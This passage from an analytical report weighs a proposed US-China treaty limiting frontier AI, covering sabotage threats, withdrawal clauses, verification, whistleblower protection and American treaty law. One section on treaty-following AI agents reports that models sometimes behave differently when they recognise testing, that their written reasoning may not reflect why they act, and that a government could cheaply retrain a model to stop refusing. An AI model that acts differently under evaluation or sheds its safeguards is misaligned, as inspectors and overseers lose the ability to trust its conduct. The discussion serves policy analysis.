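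A deposit would be quicker. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could promise not to misuse an AI advantage, explores an escrow in which a country hands valuable assets to a third party and loses them if it breaks its word. The paper describes the idea as speculative and US acceptance as very unlikely. Scher and colleagues mention versions for AI, such as placing important data centres in third countries or letting the United States and China install switches that could permanently shut down each other's chips. A switch could work within hours, fast enough to stop a training run, but both governments would have to accept the risk that it could be misused in a crisis.

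### Sabotage and force

Article XII of MIRI's draft would let any party use force against a project to build superintelligence, as a last resort and on "credible evidence". Permitted measures include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

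Under the draft, the council would review an attack only after it had begun. The United States could therefore bomb a Chinese warehouse without prior approval, although it would need China's consent to inspect it. A government that could not get inspectors in might see force as its only way to act in time, which is another reason not to let a suspected country block inspections.

The legal basis for such strikes is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this covers even an imminent attack, and training a model is a much weaker case for self-defence. Declaring the strikes lawful in the draft treaty would not solve this, because the Charter takes precedence over other treaties.

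Some strategists think threats of sabotage could restrain countries even without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In their account, a country would not try to build superintelligence because it would know that a rival could disable the project, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and finally with missiles.

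The best argument for MAIM is that countries would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built something that could defeat its nuclear deterrent. Frontier projects are also easy targets, because their data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, their security is lax and their supply chains are fragile. Protecting a project against sabotage would slow it down, so the threat would have some effect even on a country that pressed ahead. Governments would be less likely to start a war by accident if they agreed in advance which actions would provoke which response.

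The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows mathematically why the comparison fails. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, $D$ the damage from retaliation if it does not, and $I$ the cost of attacking. A first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

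$$V^* = \frac{I + (1 - \pi)D}{\pi}.$$

With invented values of $I = 1$ and $D = 100$, the prize would have to exceed 910 if the strike had a 10% chance of success, but only about 12 if it had a 90% chance. Retaliation therefore makes waiting the safer choice. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, waiting is not safe, because the loser cannot retaliate against a winner that controls its AI, and both suffer if the winner loses control. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two cases differ, but reply that MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds. They compare this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

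This makes MAIM dependent on timely detection and effective sabotage. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the treaty draft, doubts both in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. Hendrycks most wants to deter AI research done entirely by AI. Companies approach this gradually, so a rival would find it hard to tell when they had reached it, and might then have little time to act. Developers can also restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

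If sabotage only causes delay, a government has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better defences against hacking and covert sabotage could leave missiles as the only credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, who argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that keeps going would also pay for defences and face growing pressure, and that poor intelligence and surprise attacks are dangers of any race to superintelligence. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites the whole scenario as an example of hype about military AI.

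A treaty would make threats of sabotage clearer. Abecassis wants countries to draw the line earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of compute, where outsiders can see whether someone has crossed it. An undeclared data centre is better evidence of a breach than a change in how a company does its research. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections, and expect the threat of sabotage to persuade reluctant governments to accept them. The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, though Abecassis points out that a government cannot threaten to punish activity it cannot yet detect.

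Past attacks suggest that force can damage a programme but make it harder to monitor. After American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, weapons inspectors did not return to the country for almost four years. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do, and a strike on a data centre in either country could lead to nuclear war. A leader who knows this might reasonably conclude that a threat to strike is a bluff.

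*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests making America's AI industry better able to withstand attacks and setbacks, so that reaching AGI first would bring a smaller advantage. Such preparations would be useful with or without a treaty and do not threaten anyone. They would offer less protection against a model that nobody, including the country that built it, could control.

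### Leaving lawfully

A government that no longer wants to comply can also leave openly. Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the party itself decides whether they have. The United States and Russia have ended most of their agreements by withdrawing or letting them expire.

| Agreement | Notice period | How it ended |
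|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty on missile defences (1972) | 6 months | The United States left in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles (1987) | 6 months | The United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left in 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights (1992) | 6 months | The United States left in 2020, citing Russian violations; Russia left in 2021 |
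| New START on long-range nuclear weapons (2010) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | None, because it was a political commitment | The United States left in 2018; Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |

Neither great power faced UN sanctions for leaving. The notice periods gave the other parties time to object but did not change the outcome. When Russia suspended New START, it promised to respect the limits on warheads but stopped allowing inspections. Under an AI treaty, a similar promise without inspections would be worth very little, because rivals could still photograph data centres but could learn little about what the chips were doing.

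The Vienna Convention also allows one party to a two-country treaty to suspend or end it if the other commits a serious breach. An American accusation of such a breach by China could therefore end the agreement, even if mistaken.

MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must surrender its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond earlier withdrawal clauses. The conditions might deter a small country, but an American president who wanted to leave in order to resume the AI race would be very unlikely to hand over the country's best chips to a body on which China has a veto, and nobody could safely force the United States to comply.

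Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a notice period of only four months because members might need to leave quickly. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to match the leading members and started building a data centre, members with a longer notice period could fall behind. Scher and colleagues propose a longer period because they worry more about the departing member than about outsiders. The longer period is better if the coalition can keep chips from non-members.

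### Planning the end

A treaty could also end because it has achieved its purpose. Finke examined eight existing agreements and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. This gap matters more for AI, because the benefits that countries give up may grow each year. Finke envisages a compute cap that rises in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions, and ranks the qualities of a good condition. Most importantly, a condition should reflect the real level of risk. It should also leave governments some freedom to change their minds, be easy to check and, if possible, have worked before.

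| Condition for relaxing the limits | Reflects the risk | Respects sovereignty | Easy to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | Companies prepare to race as the date approaches |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Parties dispute whether the withdrawal is legitimate |
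| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Safe use of weaker models says little about stronger ones |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | A country whose membership is required could hold out |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Experts and governments may disagree on how much is enough |

Finke gives progress in preparedness the highest mark for accuracy but does not recommend a particular test. In an example that shows why, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When anyone could take part, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limits after the first result would have been premature.

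Finke therefore recommends that the limits apply at once while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The parties would have five years to agree on its proposals. If they failed, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. An AI treaty would partly reverse that order by imposing restrictions first.

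MIRI's draft has no end date, although its council would hold a review conference every three years and could amend the limits by consensus. If a government came to believe that AI was safe enough but could not persuade the council, it would have to keep complying, leave or cheat. Finke argues that agreements that leave members too little sovereignty are more likely to be broken. If a treaty had no withdrawal clause, a member could normally leave only with the consent of all members, though the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows narrow exceptions for unforeseen changes. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

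History does not show that treaties with an end date last longer. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date and lasted about 30 years each, while New START lasted 15, including its one permitted extension. An expiry date may make it easier for governments to sign, but they will also know in advance when to be ready to race.

The two proposals differ on what happens if the parties cannot agree. Under Finke's, a country that wanted to resume development could let the limits lapse after five years by rejecting every condition and refusing an extension. Under MIRI's, a country that wanted to keep the limits could do so by refusing every amendment. A government that fears superintelligence would prefer MIRI's rule, but one that doubts the danger would be more willing to sign Finke's.

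## Compliance by governments that their own citizens cannot hold to account

Some governments face courts, newspapers and voters when they break the law, and others do not. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that this difference would make an AI treaty a trap for the United States. Dodge and Hochberg expect companies and agencies in America and allied countries to more or less obey the treaty's limits, because the law there generally backs treaties. They expect the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that nobody in China obeys them, so China would benefit from American restraint without giving anything in return.

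Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think Beijing has a second reason to favour AI arms control: China is behind in models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They claim China already treats trade agreements this way, using the foreign markets they open while protecting its own. They cite as precedents Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control.

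### The argument at its strongest

Dodge and Hochberg base their case on enforcement, arguing that no independent court or regulator could make the Chinese government keep its promise. Their case would be stronger if they also argued that no free press or protected whistleblower would reveal a breach, and that a government that breaks promises to its own citizens will also break them to foreigners.

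Suppose a government secretly ordered a company to train a model with ten times the compute the treaty permits. In the United States, the company's lawyers might object that a statute forbids it, an engineer might talk to a reporter or a member of Congress, and a campaign group might sue. In China, the order would come from the same Party that appoints the judges, supervises the newspapers and has a committee inside the company.

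Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say that foreign inspectors and spies have a 70% chance of detecting a secret violation in either country, and that American journalists, courts and whistleblowers would catch half of what the foreigners miss. The total chance of detection in the United States is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.7)(1 - 0.5) = 85\%,$$

while in China it stays at 70%. If it takes an 80% chance of detection to deter either government, only the American one will comply. But inspectors could remove the difference by reaching 85% in China on their own. The argument therefore sets a standard for foreign verification, which has to work without any help from inside the country. It rules out a treaty only if verification cannot meet that standard.

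Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspectors have no way to check or cap chip-hours, model weights or engineering talent. They say the section making this argument was largely the work of Claude, Anthropic's model. Their claim is too sweeping for chip-hours, which inspectors have a fair chance of measuring at large declared sites. It is much closer to the truth for hidden clusters and small research teams.

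They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise, and they cite estimates that these chokepoints will last five to ten years. But they also describe serious evasion of the current controls. For example, Reuters found that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought restricted chips through cloud services. Such evasion weakens a policy of denial as much as it weakens a treaty, and without a treaty China would have no obligation to accept inspections.

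### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The best historical evidence for the argument comes from biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to build a far larger one based on genetic engineering. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet Union was already doing what the Biological Weapons Convention forbids when it signed the convention in April 1972.

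*Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, describes 47 civilian and five military facilities in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, estimated that about 70,000 people worked in them. Biopreparat, the programme's main organisation, posed as a pharmaceutical enterprise and employed some 40,000 people, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. By 1987 the complex could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week.

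The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program secret even after a fatal accident. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and no Soviet newspaper could contradict them. The American government suspected a leak and said so publicly the next year, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to send inspectors.

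The programme came to light in 1989, 17 years after the signing, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain during a visit to France. He revealed an effort ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. George Bush, Margaret Thatcher and John Major then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Pasechnik's obituary in The Guardian (2001). Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992 and ordered an end to the work. That September, Russia promised to let American and British officials into the facilities, but it never opened the military institutes to them. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has again claimed that the Soviet research was purely defensive.

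Biopreparat's history gives little reason to expect that insiders will expose a secret AI project. Of its 9,000 scientists and engineers, Pasechnik was the first known to have told the West. If each member of a secret AI team of 200 independently had the same one-in-9,000 chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone did so would be only about 2%. The comparison is rough, since many of the 9,000 knew only their own part of the work and very few could travel abroad. If a treaty gave researchers a safe way to report and this raised each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the chance that at least one did so would be about 87%.

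The Soviet leaders also suspected that the United States was secretly continuing its own biological weapons programme, a motive that better information might have removed. Zilinskas reports that officers told scientists in the Soviet programme the same thing at compulsory security briefings. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American germ warfare site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Washington had made the suspicion worse in the late 1960s by running a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

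Almost nobody in Moscow could correct the mistake. The Politburo left threat assessment to the armed forces, whose intelligence service habitually exaggerated American capabilities. Leading biologists who wanted money for genetic engineering had learned that a military argument was the best way to get it. Zilinskas relied on interviews and memoirs because the official documents are still secret, but his account suggests a danger that Dodge and Hochberg overlook. A government without independent critics may cheat because its own agencies have misled it. A Chinese laboratory that wanted more chips could tell the leadership that the Americans were cheating, and few officials would have both the knowledge and the courage to disagree. Regular visits by Chinese inspectors to American data centres would make such a claim less believable, provided that the visits were more thorough than the one in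 1972.

### The same government under inspection

The Soviet Union was still running Biopreparat, a secret program that violated the Biological Weapons Convention, when it began destroying its medium-range missiles under the INF Treaty. Soviet citizens had little power to enforce either treaty, but only the INF Treaty provided for inspections.

| Treaty | Outside checks | Soviet and Russian conduct |
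|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | None | A huge secret programme from the start |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Satellites | One illegal radar, which satellites found before it was finished |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Inspections on site until 2001 | Destroyed 1,846 missiles by 1991; the United States says Russia tested a forbidden missile from the late 2000s |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Inspections of declared sites; challenge inspections that nobody has requested | Destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of declared weapons by 2017; Britain blames Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018 |

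Every row of the table contains a breach or a credible accusation of one, which supports Dodge and Hochberg's low opinion of Moscow's record. But the breaches were much smaller where others could check, and the missile tests came after the inspections had ended. Defenders of arms control usually give this answer to the objection that some governments are not accountable to their citizens. Ronald Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" when he signed the INF Treaty, which did not depend on Soviet courts or newspapers.

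The comparison is imperfect because Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, so he may have kept the INF Treaty for reasons unrelated to inspections. Missiles are also easier to count than microbes. Large data centres are like the missiles in this respect, while a research team with a few dozen chips is more like the germ laboratories. The Soviet record therefore gives fairly good reason to expect compliance with a cap on large training runs, but serious reason to fear violations of a ban on research.

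### Do democracies keep their treaties more often?

Political scientists have studied this question mainly by looking at military alliances, because a war shows whether an ally keeps its word. Early counts suggested that allies joined their partners' wars only about 25% of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) pointed out that many alliance treaties apply only in particular circumstances, so a country that stays out of a war its treaty doesn't cover has not broken the treaty. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states did what their treaties required about 75% of the time.

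Leeds found that democracies broke their commitments less often than other states. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz had shown in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996) that alliances between democracies last longer. But Leeds also found that major powers were less reliable than small ones, and the two countries that an AI treaty needs most are both major powers.

Later work has cast doubt on the democratic advantage. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argue that elections bring in governments with different priorities, and that organised interest groups can turn policy against an old commitment. They studied whether allies intervened in wars, rather than how long alliances lasted in peacetime, and their results suggested that democracies were less reliable allies.

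Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, attribute democracies' apparent reliability as allies to geography. Democracies cluster in peaceful regions such as Western Europe, where allies rarely call on each other for help and so have few occasions to break their promises. After accounting for how dangerous a country's surroundings are, Nieman and Gibler find no difference in reliability between democracies and other states. Dangerous surroundings predict broken promises, and an AI treaty between the United States and China would have to survive in one of the most hostile relationships in the world.

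Jessica Weeks's *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) suggests that "autocracy" is too broad a category. She found that countries threatened with force resisted more often when the threat came from a personal dictator than when it came from a democracy or a single-party regime, and that the rates for those two were similar. She argues that senior officials in a one-party state can punish a leader who bluffs and fails, which makes his threats more credible, while a dictator who controls appointments and the secret police does not face that risk.

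China's Party elite could, in principle, punish a leader whose secret AI project brought sanctions on the country. This check has probably weakened since China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and Xi Jinping purged many senior officials. It also works only after a public failure. Officials cannot object to a secret project they do not know about, and those who do know may worry more about getting caught than about breaking the treaty.

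Studies of human rights treaties give the sceptics more support. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties often behaved no better than the rest, and sometimes worse, though the results were more encouraging for full democracies. Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) found the largest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where citizens had a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success. The treaties changed little in stable autocracies.

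Changes in monitoring may explain part of Hathaway's result. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors have become stricter, which makes recent behaviour look worse than it is. After he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the convention against torture had better records. Simmons's main point still fits the argument against an AI treaty well, because the pressure to keep these promises came from people inside the country.

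The threat of retaliation in kind also puts pressure on governments to comply with arms control treaties, but not with human rights treaties. If China trains a forbidden model, the United States can resume training too, whereas it has no reason to respond to China torturing a prisoner by torturing one of its own. A government that breaks promises to its citizens because they cannot retaliate may therefore still keep promises to a rival that can.

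China's treatment of Hong Kong is the strongest case against this distinction. In a 1984 treaty, China promised Britain that the territory would keep its rights and freedoms for 50 years. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the treaty had no practical significance, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. Britain declared China in breach but could do little about it. China had made this promise to a foreign government, and broke it when it had little to lose. An AI treaty would give China more to lose, but only while the other parties were able and willing to respond.

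### Secrets in democracies

Dodge and Hochberg's example of Versailles fits their theory poorly, because Germany began to rearm in secret under the elected governments of the 1920s, well before Hitler. Zilinskas describes a test site on the Volga where German and Soviet units trained together, with chemical as well as conventional weapons. As the theory predicts, the press exposed the breach. The Manchester Guardian reported the cooperation in December 1926 and the German government fell within weeks, but rearmament continued. The courts punished disclosure instead, and in 1931 a German court convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky of betraying military secrets after his magazine had written about the banned air force.

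In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how to defend against it. Government lawyers disagreed about whether this violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The public did not learn of the project until The New York Times described it in September 2001. The lawyers' argument was a form of restraint that Biopreparat never faced, but it took place in secret and other countries had no part in it.

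Democracies can also keep very large secrets. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and the American public learned of the atomic bomb only when one destroyed Hiroshima. Soviet spies had known about the project for years. An American AI project under military classification would likewise be hard for journalists to uncover, and an engineer who leaked its details could go to prison under the Espionage Act.

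Commercial laboratories are more open, but Baker and colleagues note that some leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. Since January 2026, California has protected employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. An American president can also leave a treaty openly, as several have done, and so avoid the embarrassment of cheating. The United States therefore does have an advantage in accountability, but it is greatest for violations by companies and smallest for a classified government programme, which is what China would fear most.

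### How China enforces its own rules

China might fail to comply even if its leaders wanted to, because companies and local governments have interests of their own. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. A regulator would be unlikely to stay independent in China, where ministries, provincial leaders and favoured firms can all put pressure on it. The government created a separate electricity regulator in 2003, but it left the main powers over prices and investment with the state planners and abolished the regulator ten years later. China enforces its existing AI rules in campaigns that follow the leadership's priorities, and enforcement is uneven between campaigns.

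Local officials can undermine their national government's targets, as some did with air pollution in China. The central government set strict targets in 2013, but officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, switched off monitors and delayed enforcement to protect local factories. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton into the air intakes of monitoring equipment. Compliance improved when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

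Michael Greenstone and colleagues' *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after Chinese cities replaced manual reports with automatic monitors that sent data straight to Beijing. Reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Actual pollution had presumably not changed overnight, which suggests that local officials had been underreporting it. Under an AI treaty, provincial officials might also underreport to protect their data centres and AI companies. Meters that send data directly to national and foreign inspectors would give local officials fewer chances to alter the figures.

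A determined central government can also act faster than a democracy. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from listing on the stock market, two days before it was due to raise at least $34 billion. In April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. That July they began to investigate the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York, and within the week ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app. By comparison, the US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and waited almost four years for a judge to rule that the company had broken the law.

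If a Chinese company exceeded a compute cap against the leadership's wishes, Beijing could probably shut it down faster than an American court could schedule a hearing. But the leadership's concentrated power would also let it order a violation, and no judge or regulator could refuse. Fast enforcement also lasts only as long as the political will behind it, and the campaign against technology firms eased when the leadership began to worry about growth. Baker and colleagues cite a similar retreat on AI, in which Chinese officials backed away from stricter safety proposals amid arguments that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. They say American legislators also backed off, for fear of losing ground to China.

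Self-policing by companies would be a poor substitute. Versions of the shopping app Pinduoduo exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and nobody inside the company had the power to prevent it. Chinese security researchers exposed this in early 2023, and Google then suspended the app. Outsiders in China can evidently expose some wrongdoing, at least when a company is responsible and the evidence is on millions of phones, but neither condition would hold for a secret state project.

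Civil nuclear power is a more hopeful precedent. China's nuclear regulators belong to ministries under Party control, but they have a good reputation for technical competence and work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty could also rely on competent national officials and foreign checks, without requiring the officials to be independent. The precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear weapon state, opens only the civilian facilities it chooses. Inspectors check the material at these sites and do not search the country for secret ones. An AI treaty would require China to accept much more inspection than this.

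### Inspectors who stay

Inspectors who live at a site can do part of an independent regulator's job, because they report to someone outside the government. Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 Americans lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years. They could check every shipment large enough to contain a forbidden missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Similar teams at Chinese and American data centres and chip factories could watch which equipment came and went, and local officials would find it hard to falsify records with inspectors present.

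Provinces may resent foreign supervision, and a treaty text cannot easily single out Chinese local officials as untrustworthy. The parties could present part of the arrangement as technical assistance, with the treaty body supplying meters and training and its staff visiting regularly to maintain the meters. This would improve access only to declared sites. The staff would not see activity elsewhere, just as the Americans at Votkinsk could not see what was happening at Biopreparat.

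### Protecting whistleblowers from their own state

A telephone hotline would be of little use to a researcher whose government can watch her screen and control her network. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest face-to-face meetings in a building that foreign inspectors have secured. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

1. The government regularly sends all staff in relevant jobs to the building, so that a visit does not mark anyone as an informant.
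2. Every visit lasts equally long, whether or not the visitor has anything to report.
3. Inspectors check publication records and ask technical questions, to make sure that the visitors are the real engineers and not stand-ins.
4. Each visitor reads the parts of the official declaration that concern her own work, on a screen that neither side's officials can see, and says whether they are true.
5. Agreed limits on questions and answers keep the visitor from handing over model weights or trade secrets.

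An engineer could expose a secret project without knowing about it, by noticing that the declaration leaves out a cluster she helped to install. Rewards and asylum could encourage people to speak, but inspectors would have to confirm a report before paying for it, to avoid attracting false ones. Some suppliers employ around 100,000 people, so inspectors would have to focus their visits on people in key jobs.

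The method is far better than waiting for another defector like Pasechnik, but a government could still defeat it. It could leave the members of a secret team off the list, choose people whose loyalty it trusts, or threaten their families. The treaty could offer asylum to an engineer's close relatives as well as to her, but they would first have to get out of the country. Inspectors would have the best chance of learning about a secret project from people at its edge, such as electricians, purchasing staff and chip suppliers, who are harder to select for loyalty and may not realise that they are revealing anything.

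### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

As AI agents take over more of the work, a secret project will involve fewer people who might object or talk. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on law-ai.org, describes the danger of agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to the law. Such an agent has no conscience and no career to lose, does not fear foreign sanctions, and is less likely than a person to leak. The paper cites experiments in which machines complied much more often than humans when the person delegating a task asked them to behave dishonestly.

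It proposes building agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. If an official asked an agent to prepare a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in an undeclared building, the agent would first look for treaty articles that might apply, work out what they mean and, if the text was unclear, consult the rulings of the treaty's arbitrators. It would then estimate how likely the action was to be a breach, and refuse if the risk was above a limit the parties had agreed on. A government that had come to depend on such agents would need to find people willing to do the forbidden work, which would bring back the risk of a leak.

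Current models can do some of the legal reasoning. AI-written briefs entered anonymously in a leading international law competition in 2025 received average to superior scores, although the judges found their substantive analysis weak. In other experiments, models correctly described how a lawyer should establish a rule of customary international law, but had not used that method to reach their own answers. An agent's written reasoning is therefore poor evidence of why it accepted or refused an order. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so an agent that refused every illegal order during an inspection might obey some afterwards.

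Even a reliable agent would need a clear treaty text. It could apply a ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP without much difficulty. But MIRI's draft also restricts research that would "dramatically" cut the compute a model needs, and an American agent and a Chinese one might interpret that word differently, especially if each government had trained its own. The parties would have to decide which agents the rule covers. If it covered only those in certain ministries, a government could give the forbidden task to another ministry.

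The hardest problem is proving to a rival that the agents are what they should be. At a declared data centre, inspectors could compare the hash of the running model with that of an approved version. At a hidden site, a government could run any model, including a public one that it had retrained to stop refusing, which takes very little compute. Baker and colleagues suggest that automated engineers could be trained to report violations as well as refuse to help with them. They accept that people could remove this behaviour, but point out that those people would be potential whistleblowers themselves. However, removing it might take only a handful of loyal engineers.

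## How lawsuits in national courts could strengthen or weaken the treaty

Dodge and Hochberg expect American law to make companies and agencies comply with an AI treaty. It could do so only after Congress passed a statute, and any company the statute restricted could then ask a judge to suspend it. Citizens of some other countries could sue to make their government comply. A government considering a treaty therefore has to predict what foreign judges will do as well as what foreign leaders want.

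### How a treaty becomes American law

A president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, which takes 67 votes if all 100 attend. Congress can instead approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses. It approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, with a Senate vote of 61 to 38, too few for a treaty. Presidents also make agreements on their own authority, but a 1961 law forbids them to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested whether a limit on AI training falls under that law.

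Even after ratification, American courts might not apply the treaty, because they apply only self-executing treaties directly. Any other kind needs implementing legislation. *International Law at a Crossroads* distinguishes this from whether a treaty gives individuals rights, and from whether it lets them sue over those rights. A treaty could therefore be law in American courts and still give a campaign group no way to enforce it.

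The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider his case and 50 others. President George W. Bush wanted to comply and told the state courts to do so. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that a treaty binds American courts only if Congress has implemented it or if the text shows that the president and the Senate meant it to apply directly, and that the president cannot make a treaty binding on the courts by himself. Texas executed Medellín that August, and the international court later found the United States in breach.

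MIRI's draft would probably need a statute too. Under *Article VIII*, each party "shall prohibit and prevent" banned research by anyone in its territory, so the government would still have to impose the ban. Until Congress passed that statute, an American company could train a forbidden model without breaking American law, while the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

A president who could not get a statute through Congress might turn to emergency powers. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to use clear words when it delegates powers of great economic or political importance. They saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs.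 The other three in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, so the Court has not settled how far the doctrine applies in foreign policy.

The act lets a president block exports and transactions that involve foreign property. He could use it to stop chip sales to countries outside the treaty, but it would do little to stop an American company from training a model at home on its own chips. Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) come to a similar conclusion about the Defense Production Act, which Joe Biden used for his AI order. They argue that Congress wrote it to secure supplies for defence, not to restrict what companies make.

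A government order with weak legal authority may still work if the company does not sue. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026, in very vague language, to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. But a treaty partner could hardly rely on every company to comply for years without suing.

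A statute would also have to respect the Constitution. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled for two women whom military courts had convicted of killing their husbands at American bases abroad. Agreements with Britain and Japan allowed the trials, but four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from constitutional limits, including the right to a jury.

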